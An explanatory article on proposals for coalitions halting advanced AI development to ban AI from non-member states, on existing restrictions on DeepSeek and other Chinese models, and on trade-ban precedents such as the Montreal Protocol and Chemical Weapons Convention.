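# Market bans on AI from countries outside a halt agreement

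## What would a market ban on non-members' AI be, and who proposes it?

A market ban on non-members' AI is a rule that would accompany an international agreement to stop developing more dangerous AI. The states that join this halt agreement, called the coalition, would also forbid anyone to sell, offer, host or use AI in their markets if it comes from a state outside the coalition. A non-member developer is a company or laboratory that develops AI in such a state. No halt agreement is in force, so the ban exists only in proposals, most of them from organisations that regard superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival.

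### What a halt agreement stops

The most detailed draft text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation. The paper proposes that states stop well short of artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it defines for treaty purposes as AI with enough cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

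Training sets a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Nobody can reliably tell before training what a model will be able to do, so Scher and colleagues' draft limits training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Members ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs are unrestricted. Members also move every group of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. That is why the draft doesn't require groups of that size to be moved.

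Members could keep running their existing models but could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further. The coalition's AI companies would still have products to sell, but those products would improve little while developers elsewhere kept improving theirs. The cap is low by recent standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

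In late 2025 Scher and colleagues guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. If the United States and China paused together without global enforcement, the next developer might take a couple of years. Proponents of a halt share the worry that developers outside it will catch up. The campaign group ControlAI makes the same objection to purely domestic bans on data centres in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, arguing that a plan which leaves rivals free to build ASI cannot prevent ASI.

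Countries outside the agreement also cause more ordinary problems. MIRI's technical governance team, in a post on these countries, lists the cost of monitoring them, the risk that researchers will move there, and the chance that members will quietly send forbidden work abroad. The team adds that firms outside the agreement don't pay its compliance costs and can undercut firms inside, which then have a reason to lobby their governments against joining.

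### Four ways into a market

AI reaches users by four routes, and a rule at the border catches them very unevenly.

Consumer apps are the most visible AI products. A chatbot has a name and a publisher, so the authorities can identify it. Most people get it from an app store or a website, and a government can order the store to remove it or tell network operators to block the site, without involving customs.

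An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on someone else's computers and receive its answers. The weights stay on the provider's machines, and only the requests and answers cross the border, usually encrypted. A network operator may recognise the destination if the customer connects directly to the foreign developer, but there is no foreign connection to notice if a cloud company inside the coalition hosts the same model.

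A market ban is even harder to enforce against open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and then run without needing anything more from the developer. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk drive. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a small cluster can run it. Barnett also doubts that any state could prove to others that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. A border rule can therefore stop an open-weight model only at the moment of download, and it can't stop the use of copies already inside the border.

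The fourth route is AI built into other products, such as a car, a phone or an accounting program. A physical product may pass through customs, but an officer inspecting a car can't tell where its AI came from unless the maker declares which model the car contains or which API it calls in use.

"Import ban" is a slightly misleading name because the ban would rely mostly on rules inside the market that bind app stores, cloud hosts and business customers, and a ban on sales alone would miss much of what matters.

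### Who proposes it

Import restrictions play the largest part in a treaty proposed by Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations. They designed it for middle powers, states with some economic and diplomatic weight but no prospect of winning a race to ASI, and they do not assume that either superpower will help at the start. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy writer Anton Leicht calls their paper an honest account of what a prohibition would take, but he sees no way that the US government would let other countries dictate its AI policy.

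Members would restrict imports of AI services from non-members and control exports of AI hardware and software to them. Penalties would rise as an outsider's research became more dangerous, from tighter export controls through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members would claim a right of self-defence. They would act together, partly to spread any retaliation across the whole group instead of leaving one state to face it.

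The treaty would take effect once its signatories held at least 20% of world GDP and at least 20% of world population. Below that size, its designers reason, members would antagonise the superpowers and bear heavy costs while gaining too little leverage. The population condition is harder to meet, because it requires roughly 1.6 billion people, so a group of rich economies could not start the treaty alone. After that, each new member would make staying out more expensive, and a superpower might eventually join to isolate its rival. Conjecture and ControlAI concede that this depends on timing, because a government that believes ASI is within reach may accept even complete isolation for a while.

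MIRI also recommends a market ban, but none of the fifteen articles in its draft by Scher and colleagues contains one. In the post on outsiders, MIRI calls import bans on AI services from non-party countries a "straightforward stick" and also mentions blacklisting such services. Under Article VI of the draft, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. The notes to the article suggest that members could also stop non-members from renting chips in member states or using AI models through APIs. These measures limit what non-members can get from members, but they don't stop non-members from selling their own AI in member states.

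Article XII comes closest to a market ban. It applies when credible evidence shows that a state or other actor is working towards ASI in breach of the limits. Members may then take what the draft calls protective actions, which include sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, they should try milder measures first. Trade restrictions are the first of these listed, and could include a ban on the offender's AI. Staying outside the agreement does not by itself trigger Article XII, so an outsider whose training runs all stay below 10^22 FLOP would give members no cause to act under it. This distinction may matter little for large developers, because Article II has members assume that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits is aimed at ASI.

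A third possible trigger is certification. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed an international organisation that would set safety standards for advanced AI, help states to apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. One of their models is the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport. They acknowledge that their scheme leaves open how to get states to take part. Market access could be an incentive if members admitted AI only from countries whose oversight the organisation had certified. Robert Trager, one of the co-authors, worked with others in the same year on a plan to certify whole jurisdictions in this way instead of single companies. But unless the standard included the halt agreement's training limits, a country could regain access by regulating its developers well while they continued the training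 that the agreement prohibits.

### What a ban is supposed to achieve

The proposals give three reasons for a ban, often without separating them. In a single passage, MIRI wants import bans both to make staying outside the agreement costly and to protect coalition firms from rivals that cut corners on safety. Elsewhere, the same post adds a safety reason, which is that a non-member may develop a model more capable than any available in member states, and running it would be more dangerous. A ban can easily serve one of these aims and fail another, as some invented cases show.

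If a non-member developer earns much of its income from subscriptions and API customers in the coalition, a ban cuts off that income and gives the developer's government a reason to consider joining. But if the developer also publishes its model's weights, the ban does little to keep the model out, because anyone who has already downloaded the weights can still run them.

A ban on only models above 10^24 FLOP would give members' firms little protection, even if the copies were not a problem and the ban kept out the most powerful foreign systems. Under the MIRI draft, a member company that wants to train a model with 10^23 FLOP must hand over its code, give supervised access to its data and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. A competitor outside the coalition could train a model of the same size without meeting any of these requirements and sell it freely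 inside the coalition.

A ban on foreign consumer apps, by contrast, would immediately shelter the coalition's own chatbot companies from competition. If the barred developer makes most of its money at home or relies on state funding, the lost sales will not persuade its government to join the agreement.

On MIRI's account, a single superintelligence that escapes human control threatens everyone, wherever it runs and whether or not it has customers in the coalition. No market rule can directly prevent this, so "keeping dangerous systems out" can only mean preventing harm from their use inside member states. A ban could reduce the danger from superintelligence only indirectly, by shrinking the revenue that pays for development or by bringing another government into the agreement. How far it would do either is an empirical question.

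### Three possible coalitions

All of this depends on who has joined, and the proposals disagree about that.

In the Conjecture and ControlAI case, the coalition is made up of middle powers and includes neither the United States nor China. Its ban on non-members' AI would hit American and Chinese companies, including nearly all of the leading developers. Members would shut out the systems that their own firms and public services rely on most. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that even without a halt, mid-sized economies that adopt American or Chinese systems become dependent on states that can exploit them, while those that hold back risk falling behind economically and militarily. It recommends that these "AI bridge powers" pool their resources. Others advise them to keep buying foreign systems. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, recommends combining home-grown models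 below the frontier with several import deals for the best foreign ones. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the two leaders across the whole range of AI technology and should not cut valuable partnerships. A market ban by these states would go against that advice, so its supporters have to argue that the danger of ASI outweighs the loss.

One possible coalition is led by the US and does not include China. None of the proposals above aims for this, but it could plausibly happen if the US decides to halt and China refuses. The ban would then mainly affect Chinese developers, including Alibaba, which ControlAI describes as openly pursuing ASI. American companies that had halted would face competition from Chinese companies still developing AI, and protecting members' firms would probably become the most prominent argument for a ban. If the Netherlands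 and Taiwan joined, the coalition would also control the main bottlenecks in chipmaking, which would give it strong leverage that does not depend on its consumers.

MIRI has in mind a coalition led jointly by the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* describes the draft as a deal between the two countries that others join later, and at first only those two sit on its executive council. (An alternative version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council.) Non-member developers would then be those left in the states that held out, which Scher and colleagues expect to be few. None would be American or Chinese, and they would start a couple of years behind and short of chips. A ban by this coalition would burden its own users the least, and the developers it targeted would have few customers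 there to lose.

Under any of the three, some states will probably neither join the coalition nor be home to the developers it bars. The markets of these third countries would stay open to those developers.

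## Which bans on foreign AI exist today?

Several governments already restrict foreign AI, but none to enforce a halt. Nearly all the restrictions concern Chinese developers, above all DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable chatbot drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Officials worried that what people typed into it would end up on servers in China. Most of the bans that followed apply only to the government that issued them. A few also cover critical infrastructure, such as power and telecoms networks. The United States and its allies have mostly left businesses and private users free to run Chinese models. The United States has banned other kinds of foreign software from its whole market, and China requires official approval before anyone offers an AI service to the public.

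### Government devices, contracts and infrastructure

The narrowest bans cover government devices. On 4 February 2025, Australia's Department of Home Affairs directed federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's apps and web services from their systems and prevent new installations. Australians could still use DeepSeek on their own phones. South Korea's defence, foreign and trade ministries blocked it on work computers the same week. India's finance ministry had already told its staff in January to keep both DeepSeek and ChatGPT off office devices, one of the few such bans to name an American product.

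In the United States, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's computer network, began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025. The Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Several states did the same. Virginia's executive order also bans anyone from using DeepSeek on the state's wireless networks, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), so it covers a visitor's phone connected to the network in a state building.

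Procurement rules go further than device bans by also restricting the AI that a government's suppliers may use. Section 1532 of the 2026 US defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets defence policy, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require the removal of "covered" AI from the Pentagon's systems (text in AGORA's *Guidance and Prohibition on Use of Certain Artificial Intelligence*). The term includes AI from DeepSeek and its parent company High Flyer and, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), extends to systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Contractors may not use covered AI either, though the Secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as scientific research. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* describes the contractor ban as a limit on what firms use while performing defence or intelligence contracts. On that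 reading, a contractor could still use a Chinese model for its other customers.

On 31 January 2025 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said that public bodies and critical infrastructure, including state schools and state-owned companies, should not use DeepSeek. In July 2025 the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products in public administration, and the national cybersecurity agency issued a warning, which operators of important networks must consider when they assess their risks. The warning exempted DeepSeek's open models where an organisation runs them locally, with no connection to the company's servers. That exemption makes sense if the concern is data leaving the country, but not if a halt coalition wants to keep out the models themselves.

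These measures also give little help to a coalition of middle powers, since hardly any of them touch American AI.

### The American measures of 2025 and 2026

The broadest American proposal is a bill that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, introduced on 29 January 2025, within days of DeepSeek's breakthrough. It would prohibit the import of any AI technology developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment. Violators would face the penalties in export-control law, which allows up to 20 years in prison, and news reports interpreted the bill as covering people who simply downloaded DeepSeek. Congress has not passed it. It is the American measure closest to the market ban that MIRI recommends, but it would also ban exports of AI technology to China and American investment in Chinese AI, because Hawley wanted to separate the two countries' AI industries completely.

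Later bills were narrower. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to China and other adversaries, as MeriTalk reported. In April 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga proposed penalties for Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. His bill would require the government to identify offenders and consider sanctions against them, according to the Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

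The Commerce Department's Entity List was one of the tools Huizenga had in mind. American suppliers need a licence to sell to a company on the list, and licences are hard to get. In 2025, a committee of US agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Reuters revealed this in June 2026, and *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) recounts it. Listing DeepSeek would not have stopped Americans from using it, because the list restricts only what a company can buy from the United States. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is already on the list, and the House Homeland Security Committee notes that the weights of its newest model are publicly available.

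The administration had also considered measures aimed at American users and hosts. In July 2026 Axios reported that the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency and the White House had explored sanctions on Chinese laboratories, public security warnings, and an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on American companies hosting Chinese models. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, the Commerce Department had drafted rules on Chinese open-source models as early as summer 2025, but advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked them. The release of Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped supporters of tighter rules regain influence.

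One of Axios's sources expected a slower approach than a formal ban, using procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure on companies. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, had described how this might work. Officials would create enough legal uncertainty that banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses drop Chinese models, but not so much that the big cloud companies stop hosting them, which would push startups to less reputable providers. The Decoder points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would gain from any restriction on cheaper Chinese rivals.

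The government's firmest step was an order from Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove existing ones from their systems. The public learned of the order only in October 2026, when the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, published it. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reports that Mullin signed it on 26 June, but MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* gives 24 July. The order in the Register carries a release date of 24 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception. If that period began on 24 July, it ended four weeks before publication.

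The order covers DeepSeek's own products and third-party products built on DeepSeek. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders, but Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) explains that the civilian order has the broader definition. Contractors whose agreements contain the relevant clauses must make a reasonable search for DeepSeek in what they supplied to the government and in the tools they used for the work, including anything from subcontractors. They must report any they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

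Homeland Security's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's apps and servers. The department objects that the company stores data in China, where the authorities have wide powers to obtain it, and that prompts from government staff could reveal sensitive information. An agency that ran the weights on its own computers would not have to send anything to China, but the department's other warnings, about malware hidden in the models and inaccurate or biased answers, would still apply. The department did not base the ban on how capable or dangerous DeepSeek's models might become. The law behind the order also applies to companies from countries other than China. The first order that officials published under it, in September 2025, excluded the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis from intelligence agencies' purchases, as PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* describes.

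### The House report of November 2026

While the order was still unpublished, the House committees on homeland security and on competition with China were investigating how American companies use Chinese models. They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In July the chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote that these models had practical advantages and called for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in sensitive uses, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

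The committees' report of 20 November contains 12 recommendations. The restrictive ones, which Yeni Şafak summarises, would extend the existing limits beyond DeepSeek. The committees want to ban Chinese-developed AI from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, remove it from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on it.

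To make such rules workable, the committees propose an AI "bill of materials", which would list the models and components inside a product, and standards for identifying where a model came from. They acknowledge that much of current use is hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

The committees also recommend a dedicated channel for intelligence on AI threats, better testing of foreign models for weaknesses, and an independent board to investigate serious incidents. They call for tougher action against distillation, closer scrutiny of American firms that sell training data to Chinese laboratories, and common standards with allies.

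The committees also recommend a national programme to build competitive American open-weight models. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, it would offer developers public computing power, shared facilities for testing models and lawful access to leading American models for training. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, considers this the best idea in the report but finds the report's account of the security risks vague. The committees did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a data leak. Under a halt agreement, any new American model would have to stay within the training limits, so it might be less capable than the Chinese models it was meant to replace.

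None of the recommendations is law. The 2027 defence authorisation act might include some of them, but Congress had not finished it by 1 December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add limits on chip exports to the final version. Those limits would restrict what China can buy but would leave Chinese models on the American market. The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so Garbarino and Moolenaar, both Republicans, will lose their committee chairs in January.

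### Why businesses can still use Chinese models

Under the regulations behind the DeepSeek order, published on govinfo, such orders do not require private organisations to remove a product or stop buying it, except where an order applies to federal contractors and their subcontractors. Section 1532 likewise applies to the Pentagon and companies working for it. A retailer with no federal contracts can therefore build its customer service on DeepSeek, and a student can download the weights at home.

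Many companies use Chinese models. Airbnb uses models from Alibaba in customer support, and DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models. On OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many different models, 60% of American traffic in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren. That figure covers only one service and misses companies that run the weights themselves, but it suggests that a year and a half of government bans had not driven Chinese models out of commercial use.

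Political pressure can still change what companies do. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, had built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", though no law required it to. This is weak evidence for the effect of pressure, however, because SpaceX bought Cursor in August and has a commercial reason to replace Kimi with its own competing models, Grok.

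### Two American bans on a whole market

In early 2025, Italy and South Korea acted against the DeepSeek app for all users on data-protection grounds. The American TikTok law of 2024 targets apps by their ownership. The closest American precedents for a general ban on foreign AI models are restrictions on foreign antivirus programs and cars.

In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security barred federal agencies from using software from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the law behind the DeepSeek order to that decision. In June 2024 the Commerce Department extended the Kaspersky ban to the whole American market. It relied on a 2019 executive order that lets it prohibit information technology deals that involve a foreign adversary and create unacceptable risks. The president issued that order under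 the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977.

The Commerce Department phased the ban in over about 100 days. From 20 July 2024, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with American customers. It could keep updating existing customers' software until 29 September. On that date, the department also banned reselling Kaspersky's software or including it in other products. Training, consulting and threat-intelligence services were exempt, and people who kept using the software faced no penalty.

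The Commerce Department hardly needed to punish users, because antivirus software soon loses its value without updates on new threats. The same order against DeepSeek would stop American companies from selling or hosting its models, but copies already in use would keep working even without updates.

In January 2025 Commerce used the same power for cars. Its connected-vehicle rule prohibits the import and sale of vehicles if the software that links them to outside networks or drives them automatically comes from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. Since automated driving depends on AI, the rule already keeps one kind of Chinese AI out of the American market.

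The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a related ban on communications hardware with model year 2030. Vehicles heavier than about 4.5 tonnes are exempt, as are manufacturers that make fewer than 1,000 vehicles in a model year. Carmakers may also keep software written before 17 March 2026 if no Chinese or Russian company maintains or alters it afterwards. Open-source software is exempt too, unless a company has modified it for its own products without sharing the result. An equally broad open-source exemption in a market ban on AI could let in many of the models the ban was meant to stop.

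The Commerce Department makes manufacturers and importers declare that their products comply. This is practical for an industry with few manufacturers, each with its own suppliers and records. A ban on AI models would have to cover far more businesses, including small ones that downloaded a model for free and have no contract with its developer.

### China's approval system

China controls foreign AI through a licensing system that also applies to domestic companies. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. The regulator can have a foreign service blocked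 if it breaks the rules. Shortly before the rules took effect, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese app store.

The Measures do not apply to AI that a company uses internally and does not offer to the public. This let Microsoft keep supplying OpenAI's models to eligible business customers in China in 2024, from data centres outside the mainland, after OpenAI cut off direct access. For companies offering a service to the public, the regulator's technical guidelines of February 2024 required any service built on somebody else's model to use a model already on file. This made it difficult to build a Chinese chatbot on a foreign model, even one with open weights.

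The best-known American chatbots are unavailable in mainland China, partly because the Chinese government restricts them and partly because their developers don't offer them there. Chinese network filters block OpenAI's and Google's websites. According to Nikkei Asia, regulators told Tencent and Ant Group in February 2023 not to offer ChatGPT through their platforms. But OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, and in July 2024 it began to block API traffic from there. Google does not offer its Gemini app there either. In September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, barred majority Chinese-owned companies from using its services, wherever they are based.

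If a US-led coalition banned Chinese AI, China would have few American chatbots left to ban in return, though it could retaliate against other goods. For the same reason, American developers would lose little direct income from Chinese consumers if China joined a coalition and the United States did not.

The House committees note that China has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, other countries would lose access to those models without having banned them.

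## Have treaties used trade bans to make outsiders join?

Several treaties restrict trade with countries that have not joined them. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note on a possible plastics treaty, lists examples from treaties on endangered species, hazardous waste and the ozone layer. It explains that such rules both give countries a reason to join and prevent outsiders from profiting from members' efforts. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is the most successful example, and designing it involved much the same choices as designing a market ban on AI would.

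### The Montreal Protocol's three steps

The protocol first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in fridges, aerosols and electronics cleaning, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Its Article 4 set out three planned steps against countries outside the treaty.

The first ban covered the chemicals themselves. Members had to stop importing them from outsiders in January 1990 and stop exporting them to outsiders in 1993. An outsider without its own factories would lose its whole supply, while members could cut back gradually.

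The second step covered products that contained the chemicals. Members agreed on a list of six groups, including fridges, car air conditioners and aerosols. The list took effect in May 1992, and members then had a year to ban imports of these products from outsiders. They never drew up lists for the chemicals added to the treaty later. By then the main producers had joined, and further lists would have taken more effort than they were worth, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

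The third step would have covered products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as flash-frozen food and circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 the treaty's expert panel reported that finding traces in some products would be very expensive, and that electronics would contain no traces. The members decided in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that a ban was "not feasible".

In a market ban on AI, model weights would correspond to the chemicals, and an app containing a model would correspond to the fridge. A car designed with a foreign model's help, or an accounting program whose code the model wrote, would correspond to the circuit board. No inspector can reliably tell from a finished product which model helped to make it, or whether any did.

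Some AI products don't fit this scheme well. An app that calls a foreign model through an API contains no model, but it stops working when someone cuts the connection, so a regulator has more to act on than a customs officer had with a circuit board. A distilled model contains none of the original's weights, though much of its ability comes from the original's outputs. Under the Montreal Protocol's approach, it would count as a product made with the barred model but not containing it, the category that members gave up on restricting.

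A ban only as broad as the Montreal Protocol's would therefore leave foreign manufacturers and software firms free to use the most capable AI available and sell what they make with it in coalition countries. If AI makes these foreign firms much more productive, coalition firms will still face the competition the ban was supposed to protect them from.

The Montreal Protocol also has an exemption that the AI proposals lack. Under paragraph 8 of UNEP's *Article 4*, a country outside the treaty can keep trading if the members find that it complies fully with the treaty's controls and it has submitted data to prove it. A similar clause in a halt agreement would help Taiwan, which cannot join most UN treaties but makes most of the world's advanced chips. Compliance would be harder to prove, because a country would have to show that none of its chips had been used in a forbidden training run.

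### Trade, money and substitutes

By 1997, 163 countries had joined the Montreal Protocol. The 24 that had not joined had a combined population of about 120 million. Every UN member has since ratified the protocol. It is hard to say how much the trade rules contributed to this.

South Korea is the best evidence that the trade rules mattered. Its production of the chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected the switch to substitutes to cost much more than the treaty's fund would pay. But its electronics industry exported $13.5 billion of goods in 1989, and the rules threatened its access to American and European buyers. South Korea joined in 1992. The threat to electronics came largely from the third step, which the members abandoned as unworkable a year later, so South Korea may have joined partly because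 of a threat that they could not have carried out.

A coalition banning AI could hardly count on the same luck, since governments already know how difficult it is to trace a model's use.

India and China wanted money to join the treaty. Few developing countries other than Mexico joined before 1990, although it already had the trade rules and gave them ten extra years to comply. In 1990, members agreed to create a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs. It started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover India and China, and both had joined by the end of 1992. The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the trade rules from those of the fund. But it suggests that the fund brought in the largest developing countries, which left such small markets open to outsiders that almost every other country had good reason to join.

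Substitutes made all of this easier. In 1987 American companies sold more than $500 million worth of CFCs a year, and industry insisted that it had no affordable alternative. Many users found one sooner and more cheaply than anyone had predicted, and some electronics firms saved money by redesigning their production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning. The companies making CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*), so they gained a new market when the treaty closed the old one.

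The negotiators disagreed about what the trade rules were for. Some told Brack, who wrote a chapter on the rules, that the main aim was to get countries to join. Others thought the aim was to stop factories from moving abroad, and that getting countries to join was a side effect. Few factories did move, perhaps because of the trade rules or perhaps because few countries remained outside the treaty.

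### Chemicals, diamonds and fish

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Members may not trade chemicals on the first schedule, the most dangerous, with outsiders. Since April 2000 the same ban has applied to the second schedule, which includes weapon ingredients that also have some industrial uses. Members may still export chemicals on the third schedule, which are used in bulk by industry, to outsiders if the buyer's government certifies that the chemicals are for peaceful use and will not be passed on.

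The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on trading certain chemicals with non-members probably helped to bring in the United States. The American chemical industry warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out, and lobbied for ratification. The Senate approved the treaty days before it took effect. But the ban has not persuaded governments that see chemical weapons as a matter of security to join. Egypt and North Korea have never signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Syria joined in 2013, when the United States was threatening military strikes against it.

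Members also had to decide how much of a restricted chemical a mixture could contain before the mixture itself was restricted. They exempted products with no more than 1% of the more toxic second-schedule chemicals or 10% of the others on that schedule, as well as consumer goods packaged for retail sale. Chemists can measure these percentages, but there is no agreed way to measure how much of a merged AI model came from a barred one.

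The Kimberley Process, which began in 2003, is meant to keep diamonds that finance rebel armies off the market. Participants may trade rough diamonds only with one another, and each shipment must be in a sealed container with a government certificate. Nearly all the major mining, trading and cutting countries took part from the start, so a producer that stayed out would have had almost nobody to sell to.

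Laundering has been a problem throughout. In 2004 the participants expelled the Republic of Congo, which was exporting far more diamonds than it could have mined, and they readmitted it in 2007. A halt coalition could similarly compare a country's model exports with its supply of AI chips. If a country with few chips suddenly began exporting powerful models under its own name, the models probably came from somewhere else. But Kimberley's certificates cover only rough stones, so the scheme stops tracking a diamond once it has been cut and polished. A fine-tuned model could escape an AI ban in the same way if the rules covered only original weights.

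The European Union's fishing rules, in force since 2010, work without a treaty. The country whose flag a boat flies must certify that the catch is legal. If a country tolerates illegal fishing, the EU gives it a formal warning, known as a yellow card. If nothing improves, the EU issues a red card, which bans the country's fish. In March 2014 the EU banned fish from Belize, Cambodia and Guinea. Belize reformed and regained access within the year, and Guinea did so in 2016. Thailand received only a yellow card, in 2015. It rewrote its fisheries law and began tracking its boats, and the EU withdrew the warning in 2019.

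These are good results, but the EU was asking governments to police their fishing fleets, which many had already promised to do. It has also chosen its targets carefully, and in the scheme's first fifteen years it never gave a card to China, which has the world's largest distant-water fleet. The certificates were on paper, so a dishonest trader could present copies of one certificate at several ports. Since January 2026, importers have had to enter the certificates in a shared EU database.

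### When outsiders believe the threat

A trade ban works best as a threat that members never have to carry out. Barrett writes that members of the Montreal Protocol never imposed their trade restrictions because the threat was enough. The import ban was law from 1990, so he presumably means that no important country stayed outside the treaty long enough to suffer from it.

Barrett argues that outsiders believed the threat because members had a selfish reason to act on it. Without the restrictions, production of the chemicals would have moved to outsiders and undone the members' efforts. World trade law works on the same principle. When the United States broke the rules with its steel tariffs of 2002, the EU prepared tariffs on goods such as Florida's citrus fruit, and the United States backed down before the EU's tariffs took effect. Threats are less convincing when they would hurt the country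 making them, and Barrett notes that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe.

This affects the three possible AI coalitions differently. The US and China might well doubt that middle powers would carry out a ban, because it would hurt their own businesses and they have few local developers who would benefit. A US-led group could threaten Chinese developers more convincingly, because American AI companies would welcome the ban. A coalition that included both the US and China would make the most believable threat, but its ban would do its targets the least harm.

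All three would have one reason to act that resembles the Montreal Protocol's. If members halted AI development and their customers switched to foreign AI, those customers' spending would fund the development the coalition wants to stop.

Barrett raises two further problems. Penalties must also apply to members that break the rules, or a country could join to escape the ban and then carry on as before. And members that know a treaty has serious penalties may weaken its obligations to avoid ever being penalized. In a halt agreement, that could mean a higher limit on training compute.

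Economic models of climate treaties give mixed results. Eichner and Pethig (2015) simulated a group of countries that threatened to embargo any country outside its agreement. Depending on how much the countries differed, the embargo was unnecessary, useless or harmful. In some cases it would have kept a worldwide agreement from breaking up, but the threat was credible only if members compensated one another for the cost of carrying it out.

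### The climate club

The economist William Nordhaus made the best-known case for trade penalties. He argues that countries cut emissions too little because most of the benefit goes to others. In a simple version of his model, a country acting alone counts only a fraction of the worldwide damage from its emissions, equal to its share of the world economy. If a ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage and the world is made up of ten equal economies, each country will act as if the damage were $2.50.

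In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed that club members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from outsiders. He divided the world into 15 regions and tested four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four carbon prices.

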